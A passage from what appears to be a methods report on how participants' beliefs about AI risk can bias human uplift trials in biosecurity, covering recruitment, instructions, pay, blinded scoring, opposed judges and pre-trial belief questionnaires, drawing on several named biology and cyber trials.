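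*Patients' Preferences within Randomised Trials* (Preference Collaborative Review Group, 2008) pooled data on individual patients from trials of treatments for musculoskeletal conditions such as back pain. Patients who received the treatment they preferred did 0.16 standard deviations better than patients who had no preference (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.31). A standard deviation measures how much individuals typically differ from one another, and by the usual conventions 0.16 is a small effect. Patients who got their preferred treatment also did 0.15 standard deviations better than those who got the one they did not want, but the confidence interval (−0.04 to 0.34) included zero.

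Comparing this effect with an uplift figure requires converting it to percentage points. Suppose that the underlying performance of participants in an uplift trial follows a bell curve, and that everyone above some threshold completes the task. On a moderately hard task, where 30% would normally succeed, a change in motivation that raises everyone's performance by 0.16 standard deviations lifts the success rate by about 6 points, to 36%. On a very hard task, where only 5% would normally succeed, the same change lifts it by about 2 points, to 7%.

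The effect might be smaller than this in an uplift trial. Trials for back pain usually rely on patients' own reports of pain and disability. Someone pleased with her treatment may report less pain without moving any better, whereas a laboratory sample either contains what it should or doesn't. But treatments such as exercise programmes work only if the patient keeps doing them, much as an AI helps only a participant who keeps consulting it. Disappointed patients who skip their exercises are reasonably comparable to control participants who skip laboratory sessions.

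Whether participants want the AI is weak evidence of what they believe about its risks, since a biosecurity specialist might be frightened of AI and still be annoyed to be assigned to the control arm.

### Participants who know what the researcher hopes to find

Psychologists have long worried about *demand characteristics*, the cues in an experiment that reveal what the researcher hopes to find. A participant who picks up on these cues may try to help by producing the hoped-for result. This resembles steering, except that the participant is acting on what she thinks the researcher wants, not on what she wants herself.

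Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether participants change their answers to match what researchers expect. They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants in all, and told randomly chosen participants what the researchers expected to find. This did not change the experiments' results. Even participants who were offered money to match those expectations did not consistently do so.

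In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) ran 11 standard tasks from experimental economics. They hinted to some participants that they expected a high response and to others that they expected a low one, then used the gap between the two groups' responses to bound the influence of experimenter demand. The bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, close to the effect of patients' preferences. By the same conversion as before, that would move a 30% success rate by 4 to 5 percentage points.

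Both studies suggest that knowing the purpose of an experiment usually changes behaviour only a little. This is reassuring for uplift trials, which can seldom hide their purpose, since anyone who signs up to do laboratory work with a chatbot can guess what the researchers want to know. But participants in an online survey have little reason to care how a stranger's study turns out. A specialist who thinks the finding will affect how governments regulate AI has much more reason to care, and may want the opposite result from the researcher. Evidence about how much people will do to please a researcher is therefore a poor guide to how much they will do to advance a cause.

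Ability matters too. A survey respondent can tick any box at no cost. In a difficult laboratory or hacking task, nobody can succeed just by wanting to, but anyone can fail on purpose. Deliberate steering should therefore work mainly by lowering performance, and simple arithmetic gives its size:

fall in an arm's success rate = share of the arm that fails deliberately × success rate in good faith

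In the invented trial, 20% of participants succeed without AI and 30% succeed with it. If a tenth of the control participants failed on purpose to make AI look dangerous, the control rate would fall to 18% and the uplift would rise from 10 percentage points to 12. If a tenth of the AI arm failed on purpose to make AI look harmless, its rate would fall to 27% and the uplift would shrink to 7 points. The change is larger in the second case because more people in the AI arm would otherwise have succeeded. In an arm where only 5% would otherwise succeed, deliberate failure by a tenth of participants would change the uplift by only half a point.

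A participant could also raise her score by working harder than she otherwise would, but only as far as her ability and the AI's advice allow. This extra effort matters most when ordinary participants are not trying very hard, because she then has more room to outdo them.

### A range for uplift trials

No published uplift trial is known to have tested whether participants' beliefs about AI risk changed its result, and none of the experiments above did so either. METR's trial and the sham-AI studies concern expected uplift, the medical trials concern preferences, and the studies of demand effects concern a wish to please. The figures below are therefore judgements about how large the distortion could plausibly be, and better evidence could overturn them.

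| Kind of trial | Plausible shift in the measured uplift | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Objective scoring, success rates of roughly 20% to 50%, few participants with a strong stake | Up to about 5 percentage points in either direction, and often close to zero | Little effect in sham-AI studies; 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations in the studies of demand and patient preference |
| The same, but with a tenth to a fifth of participants determined to influence the result or unwilling to use the AI | Up to about 10 points | The arithmetic of deliberate failure, with some allowance for extra effort and for reliance on the AI |
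| Objective scoring, success rates near 5% | About 2 points or less | Few successes to lose, and a task too hard for effort alone |
| Participants judge for themselves how much the AI helped | Large enough to reverse the result | METR's developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down |

The first row is the best supported, because several kinds of experiment point to small effects. Its upper end still assumes that effects would be about as large on a long laboratory task as they were on patients' reported symptoms and on short economic tasks, which nobody has checked. The second row is almost entirely assumption. A tenth of participants may be far too high for a trial that recruits students through a general advertisement, and too low for one that recruits from organisations campaigning about AI risk. The table leaves out people who refuse to take part or leave early.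 METR's follow-up suggests that these losses can matter more than anything participants do during a study, but the size of their effect depends so heavily on recruitment and pay that a general figure would mean little.

Whether a shift of 5 points matters depends partly on the size of the trial. With 110 participants (the median in Paskov and colleagues' interviews) and success rates of 20% and 30%, the 95% margin of error from chance alone is about 16 points either way. A belief effect of 5 points would be hard to see and would rarely be the main reason to doubt the result. With 1,500 participants, the margin falls to between 4 and 5 points, and belief becomes as serious a problem as chance. Chance errors also tend to cancel out when researchers combine many small trials, but errors from belief don't if every trial recruits from the same circle of people who already worry about AI, or who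 don't.

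## Setting recruitment, instructions, pay and scoring

Researchers decide whom to recruit, what to tell them, what to pay for and how to score the results before participants start work. These decisions partly determine whether trials err in the same direction. Three recent biology trials made them differently. None of the research teams set out to control for beliefs about AI risk, so the points below about steering are inferences from the designs, except where a source reports a finding.

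### The trials and their results

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues report. The computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues came from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. The pilot study in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre.

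| | Active Site | Scale AI and SecureBio | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices, 81% of them undergraduates | 57 novices: 10 from mostly non-technical backgrounds, 47 with science and programming backgrounds | 10 employees with no experience of laboratory biology |
| Task | Eight weeks of laboratory work | Biology questions and programming tasks, up to 13 hours each | A three-day laboratory procedure, with a second attempt allowed |
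| Assignment | Random, one arm per person | The 10 alternated between working with and without AI; the 47 each worked in one arm | Random, five people per arm |
| Pay | Hourly, plus a bonus for completing the protocol | $28 or $50 an hour, with no performance incentive for most people doing the written tasks | None reported |
| Scoring | Laboratory measurements, by staff who did not know the arm | Mostly fixed correct answers | Growth of the cultures, then a laboratory test for the intended product |
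| Beliefs recorded | Attitudes to AI tools, after assignment; nothing on risk | Confidence in answers, and how AI helped or would have helped; nothing on risk | None reported |
| Main result | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | About 17% accuracy with AI, 5% without | 4 of 5 finished with AI, 3 of 5 without |

Active Site's main result was inconclusive. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility of no effect. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish it.

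Novices with AI were about three and a half times as accurate as novices without it, an uplift of roughly 12 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so they rise faster than accuracy does. Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The two arms scored about the same on the eighth, a long design problem for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper.

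At Los Alamos, the laboratory test confirmed that three of the five people in the AI arm and two of the five in the control arm had made the intended product. In groups this small, one person's result changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

Earlier trials mostly tested planning and finding information. In RAND's 2024 study, teams wrote attack plans with or without a language model, and judges' scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI's 2024 study randomly assigned 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to work with or without GPT-4, and marked their answers out of 10. Accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. In Meta's 2024 cyber study, 62 employees attempted one hacking challenge without AI and then another with Llama 3, again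 with no significant uplift. Because everyone used the AI second, practice could also have affected the comparison. These models are now far out of date, but the study designs are still instructive.

AI companies also run their own trials. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that such trials are less useful to outsiders who cannot examine the methods.

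### Recruitment

Active Site advertised at Boston-area universities, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events. Using several channels makes it less likely that one circle of like-minded people will fill the trial, but the wording of the advertisement also affects who applies. "Help us find out whether AI could enable bioterrorism" would attract people who worry about AI, and perhaps some who want to prove them wrong, while "Learn laboratory skills in a paid eight-week study" would attract students who need a summer job. Researchers who use the second version still have to explain the study fully before anyone consents, and some people will then withdraw. By recording how many do, researchers can at least measure how much selection the explanation caused.

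Recruiting through an employer selects participants differently. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' written tasks were in-person staff, and some participants had experience testing language models. The Los Alamos volunteers worked for an institution with a national-security mission, and OpenAI supplied the model and technical help. Meta's volunteers were testing their own employer's product. Employees may have a view about which result their employer would welcome, or may have absorbed their coworkers' opinions. The direction of any resulting bias is unclear. Someone who tests AI for a living might want to show that the tests matter, or might have seen too many bad answers to trust a chatbot with an experiment.

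Employers have practical advantages because they can supervise staff, protect confidential material and keep people in a study for months. The Scale AI study needed this because its ten alternating participants worked on written tasks for two months. The plan allocated about 390 attempts, or 39 per person. Comparing each person with themselves removes differences in ability between participants, which is a major advantage with only ten people.

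The drawback is that one person can greatly influence the result. Suppose that in such a study everyone would succeed on 20% of tasks without AI and 30% with it. If one of the ten deliberately fails every task without AI, and works hard enough to succeed on 40% with it, the control rate falls to 18% and the AI rate rises to 31%, so the measured uplift rises from 10 points to 13. In a trial the size of Active Site's, with the same success rates, one control participant who failed on purpose would shift the uplift by only about a quarter of a point. She also could not affect the AI arm's results, because she would be only in the control arm.

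Alternation also lets participants work out which condition comes next. Someone who knows her next task will be without AI can leave the hard ones for later, as METR's developers did when they held tasks back. Zhang and colleagues limited this by asking people to work on whichever set of questions had the fewest completed tasks. Researchers could prevent it entirely by fixing the task before revealing a randomly chosen condition.

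Selection through professional networks will probably become more important. In a post for METR, a member of the Active Site trial's team argues that future studies must test whether AI helps teams of experts as well as novices, and that experts are harder to recruit. A biosecurity specialist is much more likely than an undergraduate to have an opinion about AI risk, know the researchers, and have predicted the result in public. The same post reports that the Active Site result surprised most specialists and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. Such results change what people in the field believe, so participants from the field have a reason to care how a study turns out.

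A practical rule is to exclude people who have a direct stake, such as those who have publicly campaigned on the decision that the trial will inform, and to recruit the rest through several unrelated networks. Excluding everyone with a strong opinion would leave few qualified experts. Researchers should also report how they recruited participants, which would help readers of an uplift trial. *STREAM* calls for the same disclosure when developers compare an AI with human experts, and gives the example of experts who all come from one research group.

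Some volunteers also decline to take part when they hear that they might have to work without AI. Active Site excluded anyone who refused random assignment, as any randomised trial must. METR's developer study showed that refusal can become common once people rely on AI. Such refusals can change the measured uplift even if everyone who takes part acts in good faith. In an invented example, 20 of 100 volunteers are enthusiasts who would gain 20 points from AI and the other 80 would gain 5, so the average uplift is 8 points. If 15 of the enthusiasts refuse to risk the control arm, the average among the remaining 85 volunteers is 5.9.

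Researchers could reduce refusal by promising control participants AI access and training after the trial, which might also make them less resentful during it. They should offer an ordinary subscription, not necessarily the system under test, since Active Site's participants used models without the usual safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests. People who still decline to take part could answer one optional question about why. If most say they cannot work without AI, the measured uplift probably leaves out people who would have gained a lot. If most say they do not want to practise such tasks with AI, the trial has instead lost people who worry about the risks.

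### Instructions

Measuring good-faith uplift requires people in both arms to try to succeed, so the instructions should ask both arms for the same effort. The trials differed in whether they encouraged AI use. Zhang and colleagues encouraged the AI arm to use language models, and the Los Alamos team encouraged its AI arm to use ChatGPT's "deep research" mode, which searches for sources and writes a report. Active Site let participants use the permitted models as they wished.

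Encouragement has a real benefit. It makes a sceptical participant less likely to ignore the AI, so the trial comes closer to measuring what the system can do for someone who uses it. But it also suggests that the researchers expect the AI to help, and it may lead people to use it when they would do better without it. Some of METR's developers reported this even without being pressed to use the tool. If only the AI arm gets encouragement, the uplift may include the effect of being encouraged. A neutral script could say:

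"We are studying how people carry out laboratory tasks with different resources. We will assign your resources at random. Please complete as many tasks as you can, and use anything available that you think will help."

Participants in both arms can hear exactly those words. Researchers who want to know what a determined attacker could achieve may prefer to push harder. They should then push the control arm equally hard to use search engines, videos and textbooks well.

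Questions asked during a trial can also influence participants. After each task, Zhang and colleagues asked people working without AI which of that day's biggest obstacles they suspected a language model might have helped them overcome. Answering this after every such task would have regularly reminded participants of the help they might be missing. There is no evidence that this changed anyone's effort, but the researchers acknowledge that participants' expectations may have biased the results. They could have asked both arms what had slowed them down and what had helped, and saved questions about AI for the end.

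Training is harder to make neutral. Active Site gave all participants four hours of training in the use of language models before assigning them to arms. The training covered how to write prompts and deal with false answers, and did not use examples from the study. It gave everyone a similar starting point and made participants less likely to ignore the AI merely because they did not know how to use it. But half of them then learnt that they could not use what they had just practised. Training only the AI arm would avoid disappointing the control group, but the study could not then separate the effect of the training from the effect of the AI. One compromise is to give everyone a shorter course that covers both AI and ordinary research, so that control participants also learn something they can use.

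Researchers can withhold a good deal without deceiving anyone. They have to tell participants what the tasks involve, what the risks are, what data the study will collect and that only some people will have AI. They do not have to reveal which result they expect, what earlier trials found, how the current trial is going or what level of uplift would trigger a decision. They can register their hypotheses in advance and keep the registration private until data collection ends. Participants who know none of this can still want AI to look dangerous, but they have less idea how much they would need to influence the result. Telling participants something false, such as that a misuse study is about teaching methods, would be deception and would need a separate ethical justification.

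Researchers can also withhold the name of the model. METR's post on the Active Site trial says that adding another AI model is straightforward once the participants are in place. A trial with two AI arms could use the same plain chat window for both and tell participants only that they had "an AI assistant". Participants would then not know whether they had the famous new model or its predecessor. Reputation would have much less effect on the difference between those two arms, although expectations could still affect the comparison with the control arm. Some participants might recognise a model from its style, so researchers should ask them at the end which model they thought they had used.

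Finally, keeping the arms apart prevents participants in one arm from passing advice or opinions to those in the other. Active Site put the arms in separate rooms. The Los Alamos team isolated each participant to prevent copying, which should also keep one discouraged control participant from discouraging the rest.

### Pay

Active Site paid by the hour and added a bonus "upon completion of the protocol". That phrase could mean staying until the end or succeeding at the tasks, and the two would reward different behaviour. An attendance bonus keeps people in the trial, which protects it from uneven drop-out. It does nothing to stop someone who turns up every day and makes no effort. Only a bonus for success makes that costly:

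expected cost of failing on purpose = bonus × chance of success in good faith

With a $500 bonus, an AI-arm participant who has a 30% chance of success gives up $150 on average by failing on purpose. A control participant with a 20% chance gives up $100, and a participant in either arm with a 5% chance gives up $25. The bonus therefore deters deliberate failure least on the hardest tasks, though deliberate failure also does the least damage there.

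| Behaviour | Effect of a success bonus | Effect of an attendance bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Failing on purpose or hardly trying | Makes it costly | None, if the participant keeps attending |
| Ignoring AI advice that the participant thinks is good | Makes it costly | None |
| Ignoring good AI advice because the participant thinks it is bad | Little, since she believes she is improving her chances | None |
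| Working unusually hard to help one side | Rewards it, but gives everyone else a reason to work hard too | None |
| Leaving early | Makes it costly only for people who expect to succeed | Makes it costly |
| Secretly using AI in the control arm | Rewards it | None |
| Exaggerating or playing down the AI's help in a questionnaire | None | None |

The cheating row explains much of the difference between the two trials. Zhang and colleagues argued that staff on hourly pay had little reason to use AI secretly because they gained nothing from a higher score. That is a sensible defence, but they also lost nothing by doing careless work. Active Site blocked AI tools on its devices and network, and in exit surveys only 4 of 76 control participants admitted to occasionally using AI for the study. A trial with strong technical controls can reasonably pay for success. A trial completed at home on participants'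 own computers may be safer with flat pay, or with a success bonus only for supervised tasks.

A bonus for finishing everything would not have motivated many people in the Active Site trial. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, and most of the others would have realised long before the eighth week that they would not finish. Paying a smaller amount for each verified step gives people who have fallen behind a reason to keep trying. It also fits the recommendation in *Measuring skill-based uplift* to divide a procedure into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one.

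Success bonuses may also seem unfair. If AI helps, the AI arm will earn more for the same effort, and control participants who realise this may become resentful. Researchers can avoid this by awarding bonuses within each arm, for example to the top third of performers in each. Participants then compete only with people who have the same resources, and the average payment is the same in both arms. They may refuse to help one another as a result, but these trials usually forbid such help anyway.

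It is uncertain how well such incentives would work in an uplift trial. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people judge AI answers, cites earlier evidence that tying pay to a quality threshold is effective on various tasks. That evidence concerns ordinary motivation, however, and a person who believes that a trial could affect AI regulation may gladly give up $150 to influence it. Researchers cannot simply raise the bonus until it outweighs this motive, because very large payments pressure people to take part and to stay. The Los Alamos team also warns that payment could attract people who mainly want the money and approach the work differently. For most purposes this is a lesser problem than political motivation, because people who want the bonus also want to succeed.

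Published trials should describe pay in enough detail for readers to tell what it rewarded. *STREAM* asks developers who compare an AI's scores with human scores to report this detail, along with any evidence that the human participants were poorly motivated. It notes that unmotivated people score artificially low, which makes the AI look more dangerous. A poorly motivated control arm would exaggerate uplift in the same way.

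### Scoring the work

The best protection against bias from scorers' beliefs is an outcome that takes little judgement to score. Active Site's staff used instruments to count living cells and check genetic sequences, and compared the readings with fixed thresholds. The written questions in the Scale AI study had fixed correct answers, and the researchers who collected the data could see the answers only for two sets of questions that had been publicly released.

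Researchers still have to choose the threshold, and Active Site's team changed one after the study had ended. They lowered the amount of product required for success on one task because they had been able to give participants only small quantities of a starting material. They based the new amount on what their own staff could achieve. The team made the change before learning who had been in which arm, so they could not have chosen the threshold to favour one arm, as a reader might reasonably suspect without blinding.

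Some apparently objective measures include self-reports. When Hong and colleagues analyzed how far people progressed through each task, they counted "self-reported task start" as the first step, so a participant could reach it by saying she had begun. This is unlikely to explain the AI arm's lead, which appeared at 21 of the 22 steps they monitored, but a trial that paid participants for each step would need to verify that they had started.

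The Los Alamos pilot left more room for judgement during the work. When participants got stuck, an expert offered help, for instance with writing another prompt for the AI. The expert was supposed to avoid giving away the next step, but knew who had ChatGPT. An expert who expected AI to be useless might step in sooner, or give a more generous hint, to help a struggling participant in the AI arm. Nothing in the results suggests that this happened, but the researchers warn that their help makes the success rates unreliable. Researchers running a later trial could write the hints in advance, set a fixed waiting time before anyone receives one, and record each hint as part of the outcome.

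The choice of task can also limit steering. The Los Alamos researchers recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control arm can complete, because this leaves more room for AI to make a visible difference. Control participants then also have little room to lower their results by failing on purpose. People in the AI arm can still do so, however, and if the task is too hard even with AI, both arms will score near zero.

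Written work is hard to score blindly because using AI changes how people's responses read. Zhang and colleagues estimated that responses written with AI were about 38 words longer than those written without it. The AI-assisted responses also contained more step-by-step lists and connecting words such as "therefore". A specialist who scores many plans may learn to recognise those from the AI arm even with the names removed, and her opinion of AI can then affect her scores.

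Researchers can have software rewrite all answers in one format before marking, though this risks changing the content. They can also ask scorers to guess which arm each answer came from. If the guesses are no better than chance, the blinding probably worked. If they are better than chance, the writing style may have revealed the arm, or the AI arm may have done better work and scorers expected it to. Comparing guesses among answers of similar quality helps to separate these explanations. A detailed marking scheme limits how much scorers' expectations can affect the scores, because checking for ten named elements leaves less room for judgement than rating "feasibility" from 1 to 10.

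METR's post expects this to become more difficult. It is clear whether a novice has reproduced an established procedure, but there may be no agreed measure of success when experts use AI to design something new. The trials that most need expert participants will then also depend most on expert judges. The participants are likely to hold strong views, and the judges are likely to share them.

### When a participant's judgement is the result

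In an expert red-team exercise, the specialist often chooses what to ask the AI and when to stop, as well as rating the danger, and her beliefs can affect all three. If she thinks the system is dangerous, she may keep going until she finds something alarming, and may read a vague answer as a useful one. If she thinks the danger is exaggerated, she may stop after a few refusals. Neither behavior would be dishonest, and both would be hard to detect without a control arm.

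Recchia and colleagues studied the related problem of how people judge a system they already believe is competent. They point out that even trained evaluators may assume a model is very capable, since otherwise nobody would be paying them to evaluate it. In the first of two experiments, they recruited 192 people online to answer difficult questions, each with two possible answers. Participants could discuss each question with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of the questions correctly, and the researchers told them the model was right most of the time but not always. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers.

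Reading both sides gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on questions that the model got wrong. In the second experiment, participants read long answers from the model and then researched the claims online. One group also had the model's guidance on how to research them. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

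The second result is more worrying for red-team exercises because it suggests that letting a specialist look things up may not correct a mistaken first impression, and could strengthen it. However, the participants were not specialists, and they judged whether answers were correct rather than whether they were dangerous. The researchers also told all of them the same thing about the model's reliability, so the experiments do not show how much different beliefs would have changed their judgements. A direct test would tell a randomly chosen group of judges that a set of answers came from a powerful new model, tell the other judges that the same answers came from an old one, and compare the two groups' danger ratings.

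### Pairing judges with opposed views

If judgement is unavoidable, researchers can give each piece of work to two judges who disagree about AI risk. Suppose each judge scores written plans out of 10. When the worried judge suspects that someone used AI, she adds 1.5 points to what the plan deserves. The sceptical judge subtracts 1 point in the same situation. With the worried judge alone, suspected AI plans would score 1.5 points too high. The average of the two judges is too high by only 0.25:

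error in the average = (1.5 − 1.0) ÷ 2 = 0.25

The gap between the judges' marks is 2.5 points on plans that they suspect of being AI-assisted and should be close to zero on the others. A researcher who saw that pattern would know that the judges' opinions were affecting the scores, which they could not learn from a single judge's marks.

Pairing judges works only to the extent that their errors point in opposite directions. Two judges who disagree about AI risk can still make the same mistake if they expect the AI to help equally. For example, a worried specialist and a sceptical engineer may both think that chatbots write excellent laboratory plans, and both will then overrate a fluent but useless one. Researchers should therefore choose judges who disagree about how much the AI helps on this kind of task, as well as about its dangers. They can identify such judges with a questionnaire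 before the exercise.

Before seeing any work, the two judges should agree on a marking scheme and on what a successful answer must contain. They should then score separately and record their marks before talking to each other, so that the more senior or confident judge does not decide both scores. If their scores differ by more than an agreed amount, each can explain their score in writing, and a third person who has not seen their names can settle it. Recchia and colleagues' first experiment gives some support for making judges read the opposing case, at least where the system is wrong, though it tested arguments written by a model rather than a human opponent.

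Publishing both scores lets readers see how much the result depends on the judge. *STREAM* already asks developers to report how well human graders agreed and to describe any notable disagreement about what the results mean. None of the three recent biology trials used opposed judges, who would have added little on tasks scored by fixed answers or instrument readings. Opposed judges are worth using mainly for written plans, novel research and red-team exercises.

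In a red-team exercise, a second judge who only rereads the transcripts can correct an exaggerated rating but can't know how the AI would have answered questions that nobody asked. If a sceptic stopped probing after an hour, his transcript will look harmless to everyone. The specialists who question the AI should therefore also work in opposed pairs, one worried about AI risk and one sceptical, with the same system and the same number of hours. The worried specialist has a strong reason to keep looking for a dangerous answer, and the sceptic has a strong reason to check whether it would work.

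## Measuring beliefs before participants are assigned

Researchers need to know what people believed before the trial started in order to pair judges with opposed views, or to check that the two arms hold the same mix of opinions. Published trials offer little to copy, since neither Hong and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report asking participants how dangerous they thought AI was. The best available model is the survey that accompanied the Active Site trial, though it questioned outside forecasters instead of participants.

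### What to ask about each attitude

Researchers should ask about participants' fears, expectations and hopes about AI in separate questions. A single score for feelings about AI would hide the differences between these attitudes in someone like the biosecurity specialist.

A question about beliefs on AI risk should name the harm, its size and a date. "How worried are you about AI?" would combine fears of unemployment, surveillance and epidemics in one number. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a more precise question from the companion survey. They asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran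 from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Nearly all of the answers would fall at the left-hand edge of a slider from 0 to 100, but steps such as "1 in 10,000" and "1 in 1,000" would separate them.

The survey's definition of an outbreak covered laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases, so a respondent who distrusts laboratory safety could give a high forecast while thinking AI irrelevant. Conditional questions avoid this problem, because the difference between a person's answers with and without an AI capability shows how much danger that person attributes to AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus, and at 0.4% if AI companies and gene-synthesis firms also adopted certain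 safeguards.

Measuring expected uplift requires asking about performance both with AI and without it. Expected uplift is only loosely related to beliefs about risk. When Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a later trial that found a fivefold uplift (25% succeeded with AI and 5% without), the median forecast risk of an outbreak roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

Researchers can measure a participant's stake in the result by asking which finding they would prefer and how much it would matter to them if the trial found the opposite. The wording should make clear that every answer is acceptable, including "no preference", because many people will think that a good participant isn't supposed to want a particular result.

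### Existing scales

The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS), by Schepman and Rodway, is an obvious candidate. People rate its 20 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Twelve are positive and eight are negative, according to the *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*. One positive statement is that AI can provide new economic opportunities for the country, and one negative statement is that organisations use AI to spy on people. Researchers reverse the scores on the negative statements, so anyone using the scale to measure fear has to remember that a high score on the negative half means *less* worry.

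The scale is reliable in the sense that people answer similar items similarly. This is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when answers are closely related. *The use of artificial intelligence in a military context* notes that the scale's developers reported 0.88 for the positive half and 0.83 for the negative half in a small sample of 100 people, and it found slightly higher values. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* reports 0.91 and 0.85. But this consistency doesn't show that a person's score predicts how hard she will work in an uplift trial, or even how likely she thinks a biological attack is.

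A privacy lawyer who has never thought about biology could strongly agree that AI is sinister and that organisations use it for spying, and so get the same negative score as the biosecurity specialist. But only the specialist has much reason to care about the result of a laboratory trial. Similarly, someone who believes in AI's economic benefits may or may not expect a chatbot to help her keep cells alive.

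Adding the two halves together makes matters worse, and the developers advise against it. Suppose one participant thinks AI is immensely powerful and so scores 4.5 on the positive half and 1.5 on the negative half. Another has no strong feelings and scores 3 on both. Both average 3, although the first may have the strongest views in the trial. Some researchers still use a total, as in *Artificial intelligence literacy, anxiety, and attitudes among registered nurses*.

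Shorter scales take less time and give participants fewer hints about the study. The Attitude towards Artificial Intelligence scale has five items, divided between acceptance and fear. *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality* used a 15-item Chinese version of the GAAIS, which had good reliability. Neither scale is more specific about misuse. The 21-item Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale comes a little closer because it includes a statement about fear that AI may be misused. But that statement doesn't specify a kind of misuse, and much of the scale concerns other worries, such as learning to use AI or losing jobs to it.

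Researchers studying AI in defence had the same problem, so they drafted 29 new items on that subject and kept the GAAIS for comparison. That approach seems right for uplift trials too, with a few specific questions as the main measure and a general scale added if there is time, so that readers can compare the participants with other samples.

Therapy trials have a better instrument for measuring expected uplift. In *Psychometric Properties of the Credibility/Expectancy Questionnaire*, Devilly and Borkovec (2000) tested six questions that patients answer about a treatment. Patients rate how logical it seems, how successful they think it will be and whether they would recommend it to a friend. They also estimate, as a percentage, how much they expect to improve, and answer two more questions about what they *feel*, rather than think, will happen. The answers fell into two groups, credibility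 and expectancy, in several patient samples.

These items are about one particular treatment, which is what an uplift trial needs. Patients normally rate the therapy they are going to receive, and their expected improvement includes any recovery they would have expected without it. Uplift participants should instead rate both arms, before they know which one they will join. The adapted version would need testing again, because evidence from patients in therapy doesn't carry over to novices using a chatbot.

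| Instrument | Items | Risk belief | Expected uplift | Stake in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAAIS | 20 | General unease | General benefits of AI | No |
| Attitude towards Artificial Intelligence scale | 5 | General fear | General acceptance | No |
| Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale | 21 | General anxiety, including fear of misuse of no particular kind | No | No |
| Technology-acceptance scale in the Active Site trial | 12 | No | Usefulness and ease of use of language models | No |
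| Credibility/expectancy questionnaire, adapted | 6 | No | Yes, if participants rate both arms | No |

The last column is empty because these scales were built for research in which nobody expected participants to care about the finding.

### Forecasting the trial's own result

The most direct way to measure expected uplift is to have people predict the trial's results. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters what share of novices in each arm would complete all three core tasks. The median forecasts, 12% without AI and 27% with it, were well above the results. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, though the groups were small and the differences between them uncertain. Active Site was more optimistic about AI than the forecasters when it planned the trial. To decide how many participants to recruit, Hong and colleagues assumed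 success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, an uplift of almost 22 percentage points.

Participants could answer the same questions in plainer words: "Imagine 100 people with about your experience doing this task without AI, and another 100 doing it with AI. How many in each group would finish?" Novices will often be wrong, as the virologists were, but their answers don't need to be accurate, because a participant who wrongly expects AI to triple her chances of finishing may behave just as she would if it were true.

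Researchers should also ask each participant to estimate her own chance of success in each arm. This estimate is probably a better guide to her effort than her forecast for other people, which indicates what she thinks the trial will find. Someone who expects 30% of people to succeed without AI, but gives herself a 2% chance, has a reason to give up early if she is assigned to the control arm.

If the final task is very hard, the forecasts may contain little information. A participant who thinks hardly anyone will finish in either arm must forecast an uplift near zero, even if she thinks AI would help a lot with the intermediate steps. In the Active Site trial, the measured uplift was slightly negative on the core sequence but almost 14 points on cell culture alone. Asking about one intermediate task as well as the final one would let participants report that they expect AI to help with part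 of the work, even if they expect few people to finish.

The analysis should subtract each person's two forecasts before summarizing across participants. In an invented example, one participant forecasts a success rate of 5% without AI and 10% with it, a second forecasts 10% and 30%, and a third forecasts 30% and 35%. The median forecasts are 10% and 30%, which suggests an expected uplift of 20 points. But the individual uplifts are 5, 20 and 5 points, so the median participant expects only 5. The 15 points in the companion survey are also a difference between medians, so they may not be what a typical respondent expected.

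Paying for accuracy encourages forecasters to think. Franzoni and Stanaj (2026), in *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes*, asked people to predict the results of a trial that was still running, and offered a fixed payment for forecasts that fell within set bounds. This suits forecasters outside the trial, but a participant paid for correctly predicting her own result would have a reason to make the prediction come true, even by failing on purpose. Researchers should pay participants only for forecasts of results that the participants cannot influence, or not pay for forecasts at all.

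### Why the Active Site survey came too late

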